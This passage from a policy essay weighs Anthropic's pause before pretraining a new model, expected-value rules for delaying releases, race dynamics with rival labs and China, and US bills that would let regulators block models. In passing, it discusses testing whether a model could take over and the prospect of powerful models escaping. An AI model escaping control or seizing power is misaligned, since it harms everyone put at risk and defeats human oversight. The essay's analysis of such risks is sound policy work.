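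Lifland rates the waiting period more highly. He expects that if Anthropic kept to 14 days while AI takes over AI research, this would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The figures for the longer wait generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. All these estimates are medians of very wide ranges.

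Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. He and Lifland probably can't both be right, because if the delay sets Anthropic's abilities back by three days, it can't shrink the company's lead much. Amodei's view is more plausible if a new base model matters a lot, as OpenAI's Pachocki believes.

The two-to-three-day figure also leaves out the better security that Anthropic says the delay is for. If that security stopped a thief from copying the weights, the six-week delay would be worthwhile even if it postponed nothing.

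### Is it a real pause?

Some readers suspect that Anthropic has given up very little. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, one asks whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent these weeks on post-training anyway. Another replies that using such a public statement as cover would be egregious and that an insider would blow the whistle. A third, RogerDearnaley, argues that Anthropic wouldn't transfer researchers just for show.

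The transfers are the better reply, because they are expensive and hard to fake for long. But they don't show that the pretraining delay changed any plans. Outsiders could judge that if they knew what Anthropic used its pretraining chips for between November and January. Anthropic now gives METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access", so they may be able to find out.

Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, ABC News reported. This suggests investors didn't expect the delay to cost much, although rumours that weekend of an encryption breakthrough at Anthropic may also have pushed up the price.

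### The ethics of a small chance of a very large loss

The mathematician Olle Häggström finished *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), a paper on such decisions, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5. In it, he imagines that you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a drawbridge begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap to save five minutes, but you would refuse because the jump has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car.

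Häggström thinks the head of OpenAI had an even stronger duty to hold back than a taxi driver who could save five minutes by risking four lives. A new model can do far more good than saving five minutes, but the possible loss was eight billion lives, and nobody had a reliable estimate of its probability. Unlike the taxi driver, who asks his passengers, the head of OpenAI had not asked the people at risk.

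How small would the chance have to be? If GPT-5 had one chance in a million of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths would be

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000

Häggström takes this figure seriously but does not treat it as decisive. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss can justify almost anything. Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slim chance of infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God, has the same problem. Häggström points out that crossing the street has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, and people rightly cross anyway.

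The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that each person name the highest chance of extinction they would accept in return for the benefits of AI. He calls this number the Faust parameter and puts his own at 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other threats. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each release separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%. To keep the total risk at 2%, the risk from each release would have to stay below about 0.06%.

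Häggström judged the risk at the time to be well into double digits, and he did not declare a Faust parameter of his own. This estimate is the weakest part of his case against GPT-5 in particular, because it concerns where AI development was heading, and METR's tests gave good reasons to think that this one model was far from able to take over. His argument that developers should have to show that the risk is small before deployment holds up better. That has since become harder, because tests no longer show that the strongest models are incapable of serious harm.

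He also asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. He doesn't ask for individual consent, which lets each patient refuse in medicine, because no large project could go ahead if everyone on Earth had that right over new technology. Collective consent is a high bar for any technology, but the possible loss here is unusually large and nobody can opt out of it.

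### When waiting is worth the cost

If the expected loss counts for anything, the rule for precautionary safeguards applies to delay as well. Waiting pays when

Δ*p* × *L* > *C*

Δ*p* is how much waiting reduces the probability of catastrophe, *L* is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *C* is the cost of waiting.

Suppose that advanced AI would save two million lives a year through better medicine, and that delaying one model by six weeks postpones all of that benefit by six weeks. The delay would lose 2,000,000 × 6/52, or about 230,000 lives. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, the delay saves more lives than it loses in expectation as long as it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 230,000 / 8,000,000,000, which is about 0.003 percentage points, or one in 35,000.

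If Lifland is right that the delay holds AI back by about three days, it probably holds back the benefits by about as little, and the cost falls to some 16,000 lives. A much smaller fall in risk would then justify it:

| Deaths in the catastrophe | Fall in risk needed if benefits come six weeks later | Fall in risk needed if they come three days later |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.003% | 0.0002% |
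| 100 million | 0.23% | 0.016% |
| 1 million | 23% | 1.6% |

The case for waiting is very strong if extinction is a real possibility, but much less clear if the worst likely outcome is a million deaths. People may disagree about a delay only because they assume different values of *L*.

Repeating the calculation after six weeks need not justify another delay, because Δ*p* depends on what the developer can still fix. Once the obvious security holes are closed, another week will probably reduce the risk by less but cost about as much as the week before. The developer should go ahead when the next week's fall in risk is no longer worth the cost of waiting. In practice nobody can measure Δ*p* to a thousandth of a per cent, so the rule is mainly useful for showing which guesses matter to the decision.

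A company's own calculation may come out wrong because the company bears much of the loss from waiting, in sales and competitive position, but only a tiny part of the loss from a catastrophe, since it can't lose more than everything it has. Legal liability reduces this imbalance but doesn't remove it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls liability vital but says it isn't enough on its own because the incentives don't line up.

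### When rivals do not wait

The rule above ignores other developers. Amodei thinks halting AI development is infeasible, and also undesirable because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He believes AI has great benefits and can be built safely. He says that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", but does not say what evidence would change his mind.

RogerDearnaley supposes that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance if a less careful rival does. If Anthropic alone stopped and the rival took its place, the chance of disaster would double from 20% to 40%.

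A short wait is a different bet from stopping for good. Let a wait lower the risk from Anthropic's model from 20% to 18%, and let *k* be the chance that the wait hands the lead to the rival. The total risk is then

(1 − *k*) × 18% + *k* × 40%

| Anthropic's choice | Chance that the rival takes the lead | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Does not wait | 0% | 20% |
| Waits alone, at little cost to its lead | 5% | 19.1% |
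| Waits alone, at a large cost to its lead | 20% | 22.4% |
| Waits while the rival waits too | 0% | 18% |
| Stops alone for good | 100% | 40% |

With these invented numbers, waiting alone reduces the risk as long as *k* is below about 9%. A developer with a long lead can therefore wait for some time without raising the risk, but one that is barely ahead can wait only briefly. The risk is lowest when developers wait together, which is the usual argument for an agreement and the reason both Amodei and Altman ask for common rules.

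The calculation assumes that only the leading developer's model is dangerous. If any powerful model could escape or help someone build a weapon, each developer adds to the risk, so a delay that makes one model safer reduces the total risk, whatever rivals do.

A more awkward problem with the 80% and the 60% is that every developer can believe it is the careful one, and they can't all be right. Häggström notes that OpenAI grew partly out of distrust of DeepMind, and that Anthropic and Musk's xAI grew out of distrust of OpenAI. Each new company that set out to make AI safer also added a competitor. He compares the attitude "if we don't do it, someone else will" to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both end up worse off if both betray than if both cooperate.

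Amodei says Anthropic runs a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field, and that the method works to some extent for a company that is behind. Mowshowitz emphasizes both concessions. He thinks Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better safety, and that even the best safety practices on offer are "woefully inadequate".

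Lifland writes that the AI Futures Project would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to reach an international deal. It would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland shares Amodei's worry about losing to China, but they differ on how long safety will take. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland expects that to take many years of slowdown, and the American lead that Amodei describes is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If Lifland is right, the United States could not delay for long enough without China's agreement.

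Häggström doubts that competition with China is a good reason to hurry, since China's leaders are unlikely to want to destroy the world any more than America's do. This is a reason to seek an agreement with China, but it doesn't show that the agreement would hold.

### Laws and bills that would move the decision

American state laws leave the decision with the developer. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as transparency laws, which require developers to disclose safety procedures and report serious incidents.

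Bills in Congress would go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* listed three major proposals in early December, none of them law: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act would intervene earlier, placing government evaluators inside companies and letting the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and developers might produce three more generations of models in that time. A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligence, Reason reported in November.

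Amodei's proposals have expanded to cover earlier stages of development. In June he wanted a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block or reverse the release of a model that failed safety tests. By November he also wanted to let the government block training and internal use, and to let an agency lengthen the 60-to-90-day wait.

Amodei and Lifland disagree about what the government should control. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to caps on the computing power that companies use for AI research, but would rather the government block a model until its safeguards are good enough, because that rewards companies for building safer technology. Lifland prefers the caps. He supports a power to block models because it would be better than trusting the companies, but he expects disputes over which models are too dangerous because the science of risk assessment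 is still poor. A regulator can count chips without resolving those disputes, although a cap would slow careful developers as well as careless ones.
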